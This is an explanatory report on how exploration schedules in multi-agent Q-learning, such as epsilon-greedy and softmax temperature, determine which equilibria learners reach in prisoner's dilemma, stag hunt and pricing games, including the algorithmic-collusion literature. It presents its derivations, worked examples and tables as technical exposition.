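# How exploration schedules shape the equilibria that learning agents reach together

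## Learning agents, exploration rules and the equilibria of a game

In reinforcement learning, a program, or agent, learns by trial and error, coming to favour the actions that have brought high rewards. It must also explore, which means sometimes taking an action that does not look best, because it can learn an action's reward only by taking it. Its exploration schedule is the rule that sets how much it explores at each point in its learning. When several agents learn at once, each agent's exploration changes the rewards the others receive, so the schedule can affect what they all end up doing.

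Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, showed in a very small simulated market that the way pricing programs explore can change the prices they settle on. Two copies of one program sold the same product. Each unit cost 1 to supply, and buyers would pay up to 2. Neither copy remembered earlier prices. In one set of simulations, the copies explored by picking prices at random, constantly at first and then more and more rarely. Prices almost always ended at about 1.07, the lowest price above cost that the programs could choose. In the other set, the market was the same but the copies never picked at random. They began with inflated estimates of what every price would earn, and tried prices until experience had brought the estimates down. Prices then settled well above cost, even though undercutting the rival would have been profitable.

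### Two games

The stage game is the game played in a single round. Here, two sellers each set a price and collect a profit. In a repeated game, the same players play the stage game for many rounds, and each cares about its rewards from every round. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In this stage game, it is an equilibrium for both sellers to charge 1.07, because a seller who charged more would lose every buyer and one who charged less would sell at a loss.

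The programs in that market were independent learners. An independent learner learns from its own actions and rewards and treats the other agents as part of its environment. It may use their past prices as data, but it does not model them as learners.

Much of the theory uses a simpler stage game, a version of the prisoner's dilemma from *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022). Two players each have two dollars and decide separately whether to put them in a common pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally whether or not they paid in. Players cooperate by paying in and defect by keeping their money. The entries are the row player's payoffs.

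| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2g | g |
| Defect | 2 + g | 2 |

A player earns 2 − g more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the partner does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. It leaves each player 2(g − 1) worse off than mutual cooperation would. With g = 1.8, the payoffs are 3.6 for joint cooperation, 1.8 for a lone cooperator, 3.8 for its partner and 2 for joint defection. Raising g increases the value of cooperation and reduces the gain from defecting, so more cooperation at high g could reflect either effect or both. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2023) uses the same table, so the results are directly comparable.

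The prisoner's dilemma has one equilibrium. A stag hunt has two, and the learners' problem is which one to settle on. The hunters can catch a stag only if both hunt it, but either can catch a hare alone.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hunt hare | 3 | 3 |

The game has two equilibria, one where both players hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. The stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant, meaning that it gives every player more than the other equilibrium does. The hare equilibrium is risk-dominant, meaning that hare is the safer choice for a player who has no idea what the partner will do. If the partner is equally likely to do either, stag yields 2 on average and hare yields 3. Stag is the better choice only if the partner hunts stag more than three-quarters of the time. Exploration matters because a partner who experiments will sometimes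 hunt hare instead.

### What a Q-learner computes

Most of the work on these questions uses Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with one number, the Q-value, for each action in each state it can distinguish. The Q-value is its running estimate of the long-run reward of that action in that state. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and finds itself in state s′. It then changes one entry of the table:

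Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α ( r + δ max Q(s′, a′) )

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available next. The learning rate α is the weight on the new observation, and the discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. An agent without memory has a single state, so its table has one Q-value per action.

Suppose such an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma with g = 1.8, α = 0.1 and, for simplicity, δ = 0. It values cooperation at 3, cooperates, and meets a defector. The reward is 1.8, so the new value is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1.8 = 2.88. Its value for defection doesn't change, however old the experience behind it. Old estimates also fade slowly. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) point out in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that even at α = 0.25, an entry's starting value still has more than 30 percent of the weight after four updates.

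This procedure provably finds the best policy for a single agent in an unchanging environment, given conditions on exploration and learning rates. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) restates the exploration condition, known as "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration". The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, while the probability that it takes the best-looking action goes to one. The learning rates must also shrink, slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. The procedure works because the term in brackets in the update pulls towards a fixed target. If the agent could replace every entry by the average value of that term, the largest error in the table would shrink to at most δ times its size. Repeating this drives the error to zero, and the shrinking learning rates average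 out the noise.

All of this assumes that an action in a given state always has the same expected consequences, which is false once the partner learns too. If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperation yields g(1 + p) on average and defection yields 2 + gp. At any fixed p, defection is better by 2 − g, and a learner that sampled both actions often enough would discover this. But p changes as the partner updates its table and explores less, and the learner revises its two estimates in different rounds. It may then compare a value of 3.6 for cooperation, formed while the partner cooperated, with a value of 2 for defection, formed while the partner defected, and favour the wrong action. Banchio and Mantegazza call Q-learning "misspecified" in games because it estimates values for the agent's own actions alone, when the payoff depends on everyone's.

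No general theorem replaces the single-agent convergence guarantee when several agents learn together. *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) notes this for Q-learning, and *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) adds that nothing guarantees that reinforcement learners using neural networks will reach a Nash equilibrium, or even a stable policy, in a pricing game. Learners may still converge in practice, but researchers have to check this case by case or prove it for particular games and exploration rules.

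### Rules for exploring

The simplest rule is epsilon-greedy. With probability epsilon (ε), the agent picks an action at random. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest Q-value, called the greedy action. The random draw is as likely to pick a disastrous action as a nearly optimal one.

Softmax exploration, also called Boltzmann or logit exploration, takes the size of the differences into account. The agent chooses action a with probability

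P(a) = exp(Q(a)/T) / Σ exp(Q(a′)/T)

where the sum runs over all actions and the temperature T sets how random the choice is. Suppose an agent values stag at 4 and hare at 3. At T = 1 it hunts stag 73 percent of the time, at T = 0.25 about 98 percent, and at T = 10 it comes close to tossing a coin.

Agents that use neural networks often get their randomness from an entropy bonus. Entropy measures how spread out the agent's action probabilities are. It is zero when the agent always takes the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. The designer adds T times the entropy to the reward that the agent maximises. For a single choice between actions with known values, the softmax formula with temperature T gives the exact solution to this modified problem. Soft actor-critic, the algorithm in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, limits how far the agent's policy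 may move from a uniform one, which is equivalent to keeping its entropy high.

Other rules explore without randomness. A confidence-bound rule scores each action by its average reward so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. In a common version the bonus is c√(ln t / n(a)), where t counts all rounds, n(a) counts the rounds in which the agent took action a, and c is a constant. The bonus grows while an action goes unused, so the agent eventually tries it again. Because the rule involves no randomness, two agents with the same history and the same way of breaking ties will experiment in the same rounds, whereas agents that explore independently at random would do so only by chance.

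Optimistic starting values produced the high prices in the opening example. The designer sets the initial Q-values above anything attainable, so each action yields less than its estimated value and the agent moves on to the next. Exploration stops by itself once the values have fallen to realistic levels. Calvano and colleagues repeat a warning from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook against relying on this method when the environment changes, as it does when it contains other learners.

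### Schedules, and what epsilon means

A constant schedule keeps ε at one value for ever. A linear schedule lowers it by the same amount each round until it reaches zero or some small floor. An exponential schedule lowers it by the same proportion each round:

ε = exp(−bt)

where t is the round and b sets the speed. The 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues used b = 4 × 10⁻⁶ for its main case, and *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing* still takes that value as its baseline. At this speed exploration halves about every 173,000 rounds. After a million rounds the agent still draws at random almost 2 percent of the time, whereas a linear schedule running from 1 to 0 over the same million rounds would have stopped altogether.

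The exponential schedule does not meet the condition of infinite exploration. With b = 4 × 10⁻⁶, the expected number of random draws over an endless run is about 250,000. An agent that chooses among 15 prices and remembers both sellers' last prices has 3,375 entries to fill, and random exploration alone visits each of them only about 20 times. A schedule that falls like 1/t also fades to zero, but slowly enough that the expected number of random draws has no limit, so the speed of the decline can matter as much as whether exploration fades at all.

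*The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2024) sorts exploration rules by their long-run behaviour. Epsilon-greedy with a constant ε is persistently random. Epsilon-greedy with a decaying ε is greedy in the limit, and so is "explore-then-commit", in which the agent chooses at random for a fixed number of rounds and then sticks to the action that did best. Confidence-bound rules are always deterministic. Studies also differ in when they start counting rewards. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) observes that most pricing studies let exploration decay and judge the agents only by what they do afterwards, so profits lost while exploring are not counted. Its own experiments hold ε fixed and count the profits from every round.

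Papers define ε differently. Banchio and Mantegazza, Conjeaud, Carissimo and colleagues and most others use it for the probability of a uniform draw over all actions, which can land on the greedy action. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the probability of taking the non-greedy action. With two actions, an ε of 0.2 in that paper equals 0.4 under the usual definition, and the paper's maximum of 0.5 means choosing uniformly at random. In Calvano and colleagues' 2020 paper, ε was the probability of a uniform draw, but in their 2023 paper the agent explored with probability 1 − ε, and only among actions that looked worse.

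The definition of ε can reverse a result. In the stag hunt, a partner whose greedy action is stag and whose ε is 0.3 hunts stag 85 percent of the time if ε is the chance of choosing an action uniformly at random, so stag is the best reply. If ε is instead the chance of taking the non-greedy action, the partner hunts stag 70 percent of the time and hare is the better reply. Below, ε means the chance of a uniform draw unless noted otherwise.

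### What "the equilibrium reached" can mean

When researchers write that learners "reached an equilibrium", they may mean an equilibrium of the stage game, such as mutual defection or a price of 1.07. Learners that keep exploring do not play that equilibrium in every round. At ε = 0.1, two agents that have learned to defect each still cooperate 5 percent of the time. Banchio and Mantegazza therefore define what an agent has learned as the action with the highest Q-value, rather than the action it plays.

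They may instead mean an equilibrium of the repeated game, where players can reward and punish. Under grim trigger, a player cooperates until someone defects and then defects for ever. With g = 1.8, a player who defects first gains 0.2 once and loses 1.6 in every later round, so cooperating is better whenever the discount factor is above about 0.11. Cooperation is then an equilibrium of the repeated game, though not of the stage game. It requires memory, because an agent that cannot see the last round cannot punish a defection in it. Even learners with memory may reach such an equilibrium only in part. In the main case of the 2020 pricing study, which produced supracompetitive prices (prices above the stage game's equilibrium), about half of the runs ended with each program playing a best response to the other along the path they followed. The programs very rarely played a subgame perfect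 equilibrium, in which each strategy must also be optimal after events that never occurred.

Learning sometimes settles at a point that is not an equilibrium of either game. Banchio and Mantegazza find such a point in the prisoner's dilemma for learners without memory. The Q-values of cooperation and defection are equal there, and the agents cooperate at least half of the time. Either agent would earn more by always defecting, and neither can punish the other.

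Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025), in *Learning to Charge More*, describe another outcome where learning can settle, for sellers that explore by softmax for a limited time and then always take the greedy action. All Q-values start at zero. Suppose that by chance every seller asks the same high price in every round of exploration. That price earns a profit, so its Q-value rises, while the values of untried prices stay at zero. When exploration ends, the high price is the greedy choice and remains so, because no seller has learned that undercutting pays. Chica and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability of such an outcome using only this path, so the bound shows that lock-in can happen but gives little indication of how often it does.

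Some authors would call that outcome collusion. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), for example, applies the word to any supracompetitive price, while warning that high prices and collusion are different things. In the narrower sense used in this report, collusion requires strategies that punish deviations, and these sellers have never punished one. A low price would not prove that the sellers understood their market either. The argument of Chica and colleagues works for any price that earns a profit, so sellers can lock in the competitive price in the same way, without learning how much profit other prices would have earned.

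## Softmax exploration and abrupt changes of equilibrium

When two softmax learners have settled on one equilibrium of a game, a small rise in temperature can make that outcome disappear. The agents then move to a different outcome and often stay there after the temperature comes back down. This follows from an equation that describes the average course of learning without its randomness.

### From Q-learning to a smooth equation

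Suppose an agent without memory plays many rounds between one change of its action probabilities and the next, so that it sees the average reward rᵢ of every action i. Each Q-value then drifts towards the reward that its action currently brings:

dQᵢ/dt = α (rᵢ − Qᵢ)

Under softmax, the odds between two actions depend only on the gap between their Q-values. If xᵢ is the probability of action i, then ln(xᵢ/xⱼ) = (Qᵢ − Qⱼ)/T. Differentiating this, inserting the first equation and measuring time in units of T/α gives the smooth Q-learning equation, which Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, derive in much the same way:

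dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [ (rᵢ − r̄) − T ( ln xᵢ − Σ xⱼ ln xⱼ ) ]

Here r̄ is the agent's average reward at its current probabilities. The first term in the square brackets is a selection term, which makes actions with above-average rewards more frequent, as the replicator equation of evolutionary biology does for successful types. The second is an entropy term, which pushes all probabilities towards equality. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) likens it to mutation, with the temperature setting the balance between the two terms.

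Learning stops where no probability changes. If every action has a positive probability, the square bracket must be zero for all of them, so rᵢ − T ln xᵢ must be the same for every action. That gives

xᵢ = exp(rᵢ/T) / Σ exp(rⱼ/T)

This is the softmax formula with true average rewards in place of Q-values. Each agent's average rewards depend on what the other agents do, and when every agent's probabilities satisfy the formula at once, the agents are in a quantal response equilibrium. This equilibrium is close to a Nash equilibrium when the temperature T is low. *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Non-Monotone Games over the Simplex* (2025) uses a bound under which no player could gain more than T times the logarithm of its number of actions by deviating.

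The derivation assumes that the agent updates all its Q-values at the same pace, which an ordinary Q-learner does not do. In the prisoner's dilemma with g = 1.8, defecting gains an agent 0.2, so under this assumption the only rest point has each agent cooperating with probability 1/(1 + exp(0.2/T)). This probability is 12 percent at T = 0.1 and stays below one half at every temperature. Banchio and Mantegazza found a rest point where memoryless learners cooperate at least half of the time, but it cannot arise here because the agent updates its estimates for both actions at the same pace.

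### The stag hunt at different temperatures

In the stag hunt, hare always pays 3, while stag yields 4x on average if the partner hunts it with probability x. The more one agent hunts stag, the more the other wants to, so two agents with equal temperatures can only come to rest at equal probabilities. Every rest point therefore solves

ln(x/(1 − x)) = (4x − 3)/T

The left side is a rising curve and the right side is a straight line that flattens as T grows. At low temperatures they cross three times. The outer two crossings are stable, and the middle one divides the starting points that lead to stag from those that lead to hare, if both agents start with the same x.

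| Temperature | Stag hunting at the stag rest point | Dividing point | Stag hunting at the hare rest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | over 99.9% | 78.2% | below 0.01% |
| 0.20 | 99.2% | 82.9% | below 0.01% |
| 0.25 | 97.2% | 86.7% | below 0.01% |
| 0.27 | 95.3% | 89.4% | below 0.01% |
| 0.30 | none | none | below 0.01% |

An outcome's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it. As the temperature rises, the basin of the stag outcome shrinks, and the outcome vanishes when the line is tangent to the curve. Their slopes are equal at that point, so 1/(x(1 − x)) = 4/T, or T = 4x(1 − x). Substituting this into the equation above gives x ≈ 0.925 and T ≈ 0.279.

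Suppose both agents hunt stag and a designer slowly raises the temperature from 0.1. At 0.279 they still hunt stag 92 percent of the time, but just above that temperature hare is the only rest point left, and they move to it. If the designer then lowers the temperature back to 0.1, the agents stay with hare, because the hare rest point exists at every temperature. Each then earns 3 a round, down from 4 at the start.

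The agents have to stay above the threshold long enough to cross the dividing point. Slightly above 0.279, the two terms of the equation almost cancel near the old stag rest point, so the agents leave it slowly. A short excursion may end before they cross, and cooling then takes them back to stag.

The collapse comes from feedback. Each agent's experiments with hare lower the partner's reward from stag, so the partner hunts stag less, which lowers the first agent's reward too. Without this feedback, agents can explore much more before they stop coordinating on stag. If only one agent explores and the other always takes its best action, the other keeps hunting stag until the explorer does so less than three-quarters of the time, which happens above a temperature of about 0.91.

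An observer would also get little warning from the agents' payoffs. At the threshold, each agent earns only about 0.05 less than it would by playing its best reply, so an outcome can be very close to a Nash equilibrium and still be about to disappear.

If a lone stag hunter earns 1 instead of 0, and hare yields 2 instead of 3, then stag yields 1 + 3x and the condition for a rest point becomes ln(x/(1 − x)) = (3x − 1)/T. Stag is now risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant, since it yields 2.5 to hare's 2 against a partner who chooses each action with equal probability. This time the hare outcome vanishes as T rises, at T ≈ 0.321. Agents who started with hare are hunting stag 12 percent of the time when they reach this threshold. Beyond it, they move to a rest point where they hunt stag 99.8 percent of the time, and they continue to hunt stag when T is lowered again.

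Raising the temperature to 0.35, holding it there and then lowering it to 0.1 therefore moves the first pair of agents from stag to hare and the second pair from hare to stag. In both games, stag and hare are each stable at 0.1, so to predict which one the agents will play, one has to know where they started and how high the temperature went, as well as the final temperature.

Many schedules only lower the temperature. They start high enough that the agents choose almost at random, which erases the influence of the starting values. The agents then follow one particular branch of rest points down to zero temperature. *Equilibrium notions and framing effects* (2010) describes this branch, which runs from uniform play to a single Nash equilibrium, as a possible way to choose among equilibria. In two-player, two-action games with two equilibria, where a player who deviates alone from either one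 would lose by it, the branch leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium, as *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013) notes. In the first stag hunt, for example, the logarithm is positive and 4x − 3 is negative for x between one half and three-quarters, so no rest point can lie there at any temperature. A branch that starts just below one half therefore cannot reach stag.

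### How much exploration can gain or lose

Leonardos and Piliouras place these examples in a wider class, the weighted potential games. In such a game, when a player switches action, its gain equals the change in a single function of everybody's actions, called the potential, multiplied by a fixed positive factor for that player. All two-player, two-action coordination games belong to the class. In the first stag hunt, the potential is 1 when both hunt stag, 3 when both hunt hare and 0 when they differ. A hunter who switches to match a partner hunting stag gains 1, and one who switches to match a partner hunting hare gains 3.

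They prove that smooth Q-learning always converges to quantal response equilibria in these games, for any number of agents and even if the agents explore at different rates. The proof multiplies each agent's entropy by its temperature, adds these terms to the potential, and shows that the sum rises until learning stops. Without exploration, the potential in the first stag hunt has two peaks, of heights 1 and 3. Entropy raises the middle, and at a high enough temperature the lower peak disappears, leaving a slope up to the other. A peak's height measures what a player would lose by deviating alone, which has little to do with how well the players do there. Stag gives the higher payoff in this game but has the lower peak. In the second stag hunt, the heights are 2 for stag and 1 for hare, so exploration favours stag.

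The welfare loss from exploration has no upper limit, because payoffs can grow while the incentives that drive learning stay the same. Leonardos and Piliouras build a game in which two agents choose between A and B. Each earns 2M if both choose A and 2 if both choose B. An agent choosing B against A earns 2M − 1, and one choosing A against B earns nothing. However large M is, A earns 1 more than B against a partner who chooses A, and 2 less against one who chooses B. The agents' learning depends only on these differences, so it follows the same path for every M. Agents who start with A and explore little keep earning 2M each. If even one of them explores enough, both end up earning 2, a fall from 100 when M = 50.

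Raising the payoff for playing A alone from 0 to 1.5 reverses the result. A becomes the risk-dominant action, and agents who start with B raise their payoff from 2 to 2M if they explore and stay at 2 if they do not. The theorem proves only that such games exist, not that they are common, but it rules out any general claim that more exploration helps or harms a group of learners.

### Agents with different interests or different schedules

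The two agents can explore by different amounts, so Leonardos and Piliouras plot the rest points for every combination of the agents' temperatures, which gives a surface. In the stag hunt, this surface has two separate pieces. If either agent explores enough, the pair moves to the piece that contains the risk-dominant equilibrium, and no later change of temperatures brings it back. In other games the surface is connected, and the agents can move from one equilibrium to the other or return to where they began.

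Their example of a connected surface is the Battle of the Sexes, in which both agents want to choose the same action but each prefers a different one. The first agent earns 1.5 if they coordinate on one action and 1 if they coordinate on the other, while the second earns 1 and 2 respectively. In this game, the timing and intensity of both agents' exploration determine the outcome.

*Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) analyzes a similar game. The first agent gets a reward of 10 if both choose A and 5 if both choose B, the second gets 2 and 4, and neither gets a reward if their choices differ. They start close to B, with temperatures of about 1 for the first agent and 2 for the second. The first agent's temperature then rises until only one rest point is left, and falls back to 1. The agents end up close to A, even though both temperatures are the same as at the start. Solving for the rest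 points before and after shows that the first agent's average reward rises from about 4.2 to 7.3, while the second's falls from about 3.3 to 1.5.

In this game, the second agent's temperature determines which equilibrium the agents reach after the first agent explores. While the first agent chooses almost at random, the second prefers B, but at a temperature of 2 it still chooses A more than a third of the time, which makes A the better action for the first agent. The second agent would have chosen A less than a third of the time if its temperature had stayed below about 1.44, and the agents would have returned to B after the same episode of exploration.

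Leonardos and Piliouras tested two exploration schedules numerically. "Explore-then-exploit" starts with high exploration and steadily lowers it to zero. The cyclical schedule starts low, peaks halfway through and then falls to zero. They tried all combinations of the two in three games, from different starting points. In the stag hunt, and in a coordination game where one equilibrium is both payoff- and risk-dominant, every combination led to the risk-dominant equilibrium. In the Battle of the Sexes, the agents could finish at either equilibrium.

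They then ran the cyclical schedule in games with ten actions per agent, starting near each of the 100 possible pairs of actions. In one game, which had a random potential with a maximum of 10, different starting points first led to different local peaks. At the height of exploration all the runs came close to uniform play, and as exploration faded they all moved to the highest peak. When the second agent explored less, exploration still erased the effect of the starting point, but all runs ended at a potential of 9.561, even those that had started near the maximum. In another ten-action game, milder exploration by both agents left the average at 8.559 out of 10.

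### One, two or three rest points

Kianercy and Galstyan (2011) showed in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* that, at any positive temperature, the smooth equation cannot cycle forever in any game of that size, so the agents always approach a rest point. A game can have one, two or three rest points. It has two only at a threshold temperature, such as 0.279 in the stag hunt, where a pair of rest points merges and vanishes. This merging is a simple kind of bifurcation, a change in the number or stability of rest points as a parameter changes.

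The threshold depends on how lopsided the game is. In the first stag hunt, hunting stag is a best response only if the partner hunts stag at least three-quarters of the time. If one half were enough, with the same total stakes, the condition would be ln(x/(1 − x)) = (4x − 2)/T and neither equilibrium would be risk-dominant. Both would exist up to a temperature of 1, where they would merge gradually at x = 0.5, without a jump.

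Exploration can also create rest points that correspond to no Nash equilibrium. Kianercy and Galstyan found games with a single Nash equilibrium in which learning has three rest points, but only when the two agents' temperatures differ. In their example, the first agent has a dominant action, one that is better whatever the partner does, while the second does better by matching the first agent's choice if that choice is predictable enough. At a very low temperature, the first agent nearly always takes its dominant action and the second follows. At a moderate temperature, how reliably the first agent takes that action depends on how much better it is, which depends on what the second agent does. If the second matches, the dominant action is much better, so the first takes it reliably and matching remains worthwhile. If the second does not match, the advantage is small, so the first chooses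 more randomly and the second has little reason to start matching. The additional rest points vanish when both agents' temperatures are low enough.

Competition removes this dependence on history. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove, 2021) studies networks in which each agent plays two-player games with its neighbours and the weighted payoffs of all agents sum to zero. If all agents have positive temperatures, there is exactly one quantal response equilibrium, and learning approaches it exponentially fast from any starting point that gives every action positive probability. The proof tracks how the distance between the agents' behaviour and the equilibrium changes. The selection terms cancel because the weighted payoffs sum to zero, and the remaining entropy terms always shrink the distance.

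Without exploration, the agents may circle the equilibrium, as they do in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Some of these networks also have infinitely many Nash equilibria, and slow cooling selects one of them. Exploration by only a few agents is not always enough. In 100 simulated runs of a seven-agent network, when three agents explored, two of the others ended with different behaviour from run to run, but when all seven explored, every run reached the same outcome.

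Enough exploration produces a single outcome in any game, competitive or not. Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-Learning Dynamics*, prove that learning converges to a unique equilibrium if every agent's temperature exceeds δ(N − 1), where N is the number of agents and δ here is the most that one agent's change of action can alter another agent's reward for a given action. The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. In the first stag hunt, δ is 4, so the theorem guarantees a unique equilibrium only at temperatures above 4, although two equally exploring agents have a single rest point at any temperature above 0.279. At a temperature of 4, they would hunt stag about 42 percent of the time and earn about 2.4 each, less than if both always hunted hare.

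Hussain and colleagues tested how such uniqueness affects payoffs. In randomly generated games with five or seven players, average payoffs generally fell as the temperature rose. In two three-player games, agents earned more when they explored little and kept cycling than when higher exploration made them converge. Someone choosing a temperature may therefore have to accept lower payoffs to get predictable behaviour.

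### Larger games, chance and learning rates

The abrupt change at a threshold also appears in larger games. *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (2024) found that learning has a single rest point above a critical exploration rate and can have several below it when the players' interests are aligned. *Convergence and Connectivity* (2025) extends the smooth equation to many agents on random networks. Most of this work concerns agents that play the same stage game repeatedly without conditioning their actions on anything. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) applies the approach to games in which actions also change the environment.

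A more basic difficulty is that the equation is deterministic. At a temperature of 0.25, it keeps two stag hunters at 97 percent indefinitely. Actual learners choose their actions at random, so chance can move them past the dividing point. Suppose an agent with a learning rate of 0.1 values stag at 3.9 and hare at 3. Hunting stag alone three times in a row lowers its value for stag to 2.8. If its partner hunts hare 2.8 percent of the time, such a run occurs roughly once in 50,000 rounds, or about 20 times in a simulation of a million rounds. One run need not end the arrangement, but over long periods rare mistakes, as well as the temperature, can determine which equilibrium the agents reach. *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games* (2010) makes a related recommendation for economic policy. Where outside noise could push the players past a point at which the equilibrium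 changes abruptly, it may be wise to stay well away from that point, even if doing so somewhat reduces total welfare.

The assumption that agents learn about all actions at the same pace is also questionable. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (2025) describes temporary cooperation, long-lived states that eventually break down, and oscillations. The choice of time step can also affect simulation results. Leonardos and Piliouras left out plots for games beyond the potential class, including two-player zero-sum games with mixed equilibria, because the simulated behaviour depended critically on how they divided continuous time into steps.

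If the agents share one learning rate α, rescaling time removes it from the smooth equation, so changing α only changes how fast they move along the same path. This does not hold for all learners. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) analyses agents with persistent epsilon-greedy exploration in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the game's history can affect what they do next. For some payoffs, discount factors and exploration rates, both grim trigger and permanent defection are equilibria of the learning process. The speed at which the agents revise their policies does not change this set of equilibria, but it changes the basins of attraction and therefore the probability that the agents learn to cooperate.

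## Constant random exploration and cooperation between learners without memory

Unlike the agents in the smooth softmax equation, an epsilon-greedy Q-learner updates only the value of the action it has just taken. At ε = 0.1, an agent with a higher Q-value for cooperation cooperates in 95 percent of rounds and defects in 5 percent, so it updates its estimate for cooperation 19 times as often as its estimate for defection. Banchio and Mantegazza showed that this imbalance can keep two such agents cooperating most of the time in the prisoner's dilemma they studied, even without memory.

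### The cycle

Banchio and Mantegazza call the mechanism spontaneous coupling. Suppose that g = 1.8, ε = 0.1, the learning rate is 0.05 and the discount factor is 0.9, and that both agents value both actions at about 35.1, with cooperation very slightly ahead. (At this discount factor, a payoff of 3.51 per round forever is worth 35.1.) Each round then slightly changes an agent's estimate of the value of the action it took.

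| What happens in the round | Agent's reward | Change in the Q-value of its action |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3.6 | +0.0045 |
| It defects, partner cooperates | 3.8 | +0.0145 |
| It cooperates, partner defects | 1.8 | −0.0855 |
| Both defect | 2 | −0.0755 |

While both agents prefer cooperation, each occasionally defects at random, usually against a cooperator, which earns it 3.8. These defections slowly raise its Q-value for defection, until one agent's Q-value for defection exceeds its Q-value for cooperation. That agent now defects in nearly every round. Its partner is still cooperating and earns only 1.8, so the partner's Q-value for cooperation drops fast and it soon prefers defection too.

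When both agents defect, each earns 2, and the estimated value of defection falls quickly. One round of joint defection lowers it by about as much as five profitable experiments raised it. The estimated value of cooperation hardly changes, because each agent now cooperates in only 5 percent of rounds. That estimate still reflects the time when the partner was cooperating, and it is soon the higher of the two again. Both agents return to cooperation at nearly the same time, so neither learns how little cooperation earns against a steady defector.

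The agents experiment independently. Their estimates still move together, because each agent's reward depends on what both of them do.

### When the cycle can last

Banchio and Mantegazza analyse the cycle by making the learning steps ever smaller and more frequent, so that the random path approaches its average course. Where both agents prefer cooperation, each agent's Q-values then follow

dQ_C/dt = α (1 − ε/2) [ (1 − ε/2) 2g + (ε/2) g − (1 − δ) Q_C ]

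dQ_D/dt = α (ε/2) [ (1 − ε/2)(2 + g) + (ε/2) 2 + δ Q_C − Q_D ]

The factor in front of each square bracket is the learning rate multiplied by how often the agent takes the action. The bracket is the average difference between a new observation and the current estimate. In the example, the first bracket reaches zero at Q_C = 35.1 and the second at Q_D = 35.3. Defection would then have the higher estimate, so the agents can't settle while both prefer cooperation.

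When both learners prefer defection, the factors 1 − ε/2 and ε/2 swap, and the rewards change accordingly. The values settle at 20.9 for defection and 20.7 for cooperation. Defection keeps the higher value, so joint defection is a rest point, and it exists at every level of exploration.

A second rest point can lie on the boundary between the two regions, where each agent values both actions equally. If the equations on both sides push the values towards the boundary, the agents stay on it and divide their time between cooperation and defection in whatever proportion keeps the two values equal. The cycle has shrunk to a point. For two agents that start with the same Q-values as each other, Banchio and Mantegazza prove that this cooperative rest point exists if

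ε < 1 − √((2 − g)/g)

At or above this threshold, every such starting point leads to joint defection. Later passages in their paper reverse this, but the proof and Conjeaud's restatement match the proposition. For g = 1.8, the threshold is about 0.67. At the usual ε of 0.1, cooperation is possible once g exceeds about 1.105.

The formula also follows from comparing the rewards that an agent experiences. At the cooperative rest point, the rounds in which an agent cooperates must bring the same average reward as the rounds in which it defects, or its two Q-values would diverge. Whatever its partner does, an agent earns 2 − g more by defecting than by cooperating, and it earns g more when its partner cooperates. So the partner must cooperate more often in rounds when the agent cooperates than in rounds when it defects, by a margin of (2 − g)/g, which is one-ninth at g = 1.8.

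The agents produce this margin when they switch phases together, but not when they experiment independently. It is largest when they spend half their time in each phase, where it equals (1 − ε)², the probability that neither agent is choosing its action at random. Exploration lowers this maximum by making the agents' actions less alike, and if the maximum falls below (2 − g)/g, they can't keep cooperating.

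### The case g = 1.8

At the cooperative rest point, both Q-values equal

[ 1 + g + √((g − 1)(g − 1 − εg + ε²g/2)) ] / (1 − δ)

which is about 35.1 for g = 1.8, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.9. The agents prefer cooperation about 99 percent of the time and, because of their random draws, actually cooperate in about 94 percent of rounds. A partner cooperates in 95 percent of the rounds in which the agent cooperates and in 84 percent of those in which it defects, which gives the required margin of one-ninth.

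The share is so high because joint cooperation lasts much longer than joint defection. Joint defection ends almost at once because the value of defection falls about 17 times as fast as the value of cooperation. During joint cooperation, the value of defection catches up only through occasional experiments.

The same formulas show what happens at other exploration rates when g = 1.8.

| ε | Time preferring cooperation | Average reward at the cooperative rest point | Average reward at the defecting rest point |
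|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.3% | 3.51 | 2.08 |
| 0.3 | 96.6% | 3.32 | 2.24 |
| 0.5 | 89.5% | 3.12 | 2.40 |
| 0.6 | 79.3% | 2.99 | 2.48 |
| 0.7 | no such rest point | no such rest point | 2.56 |

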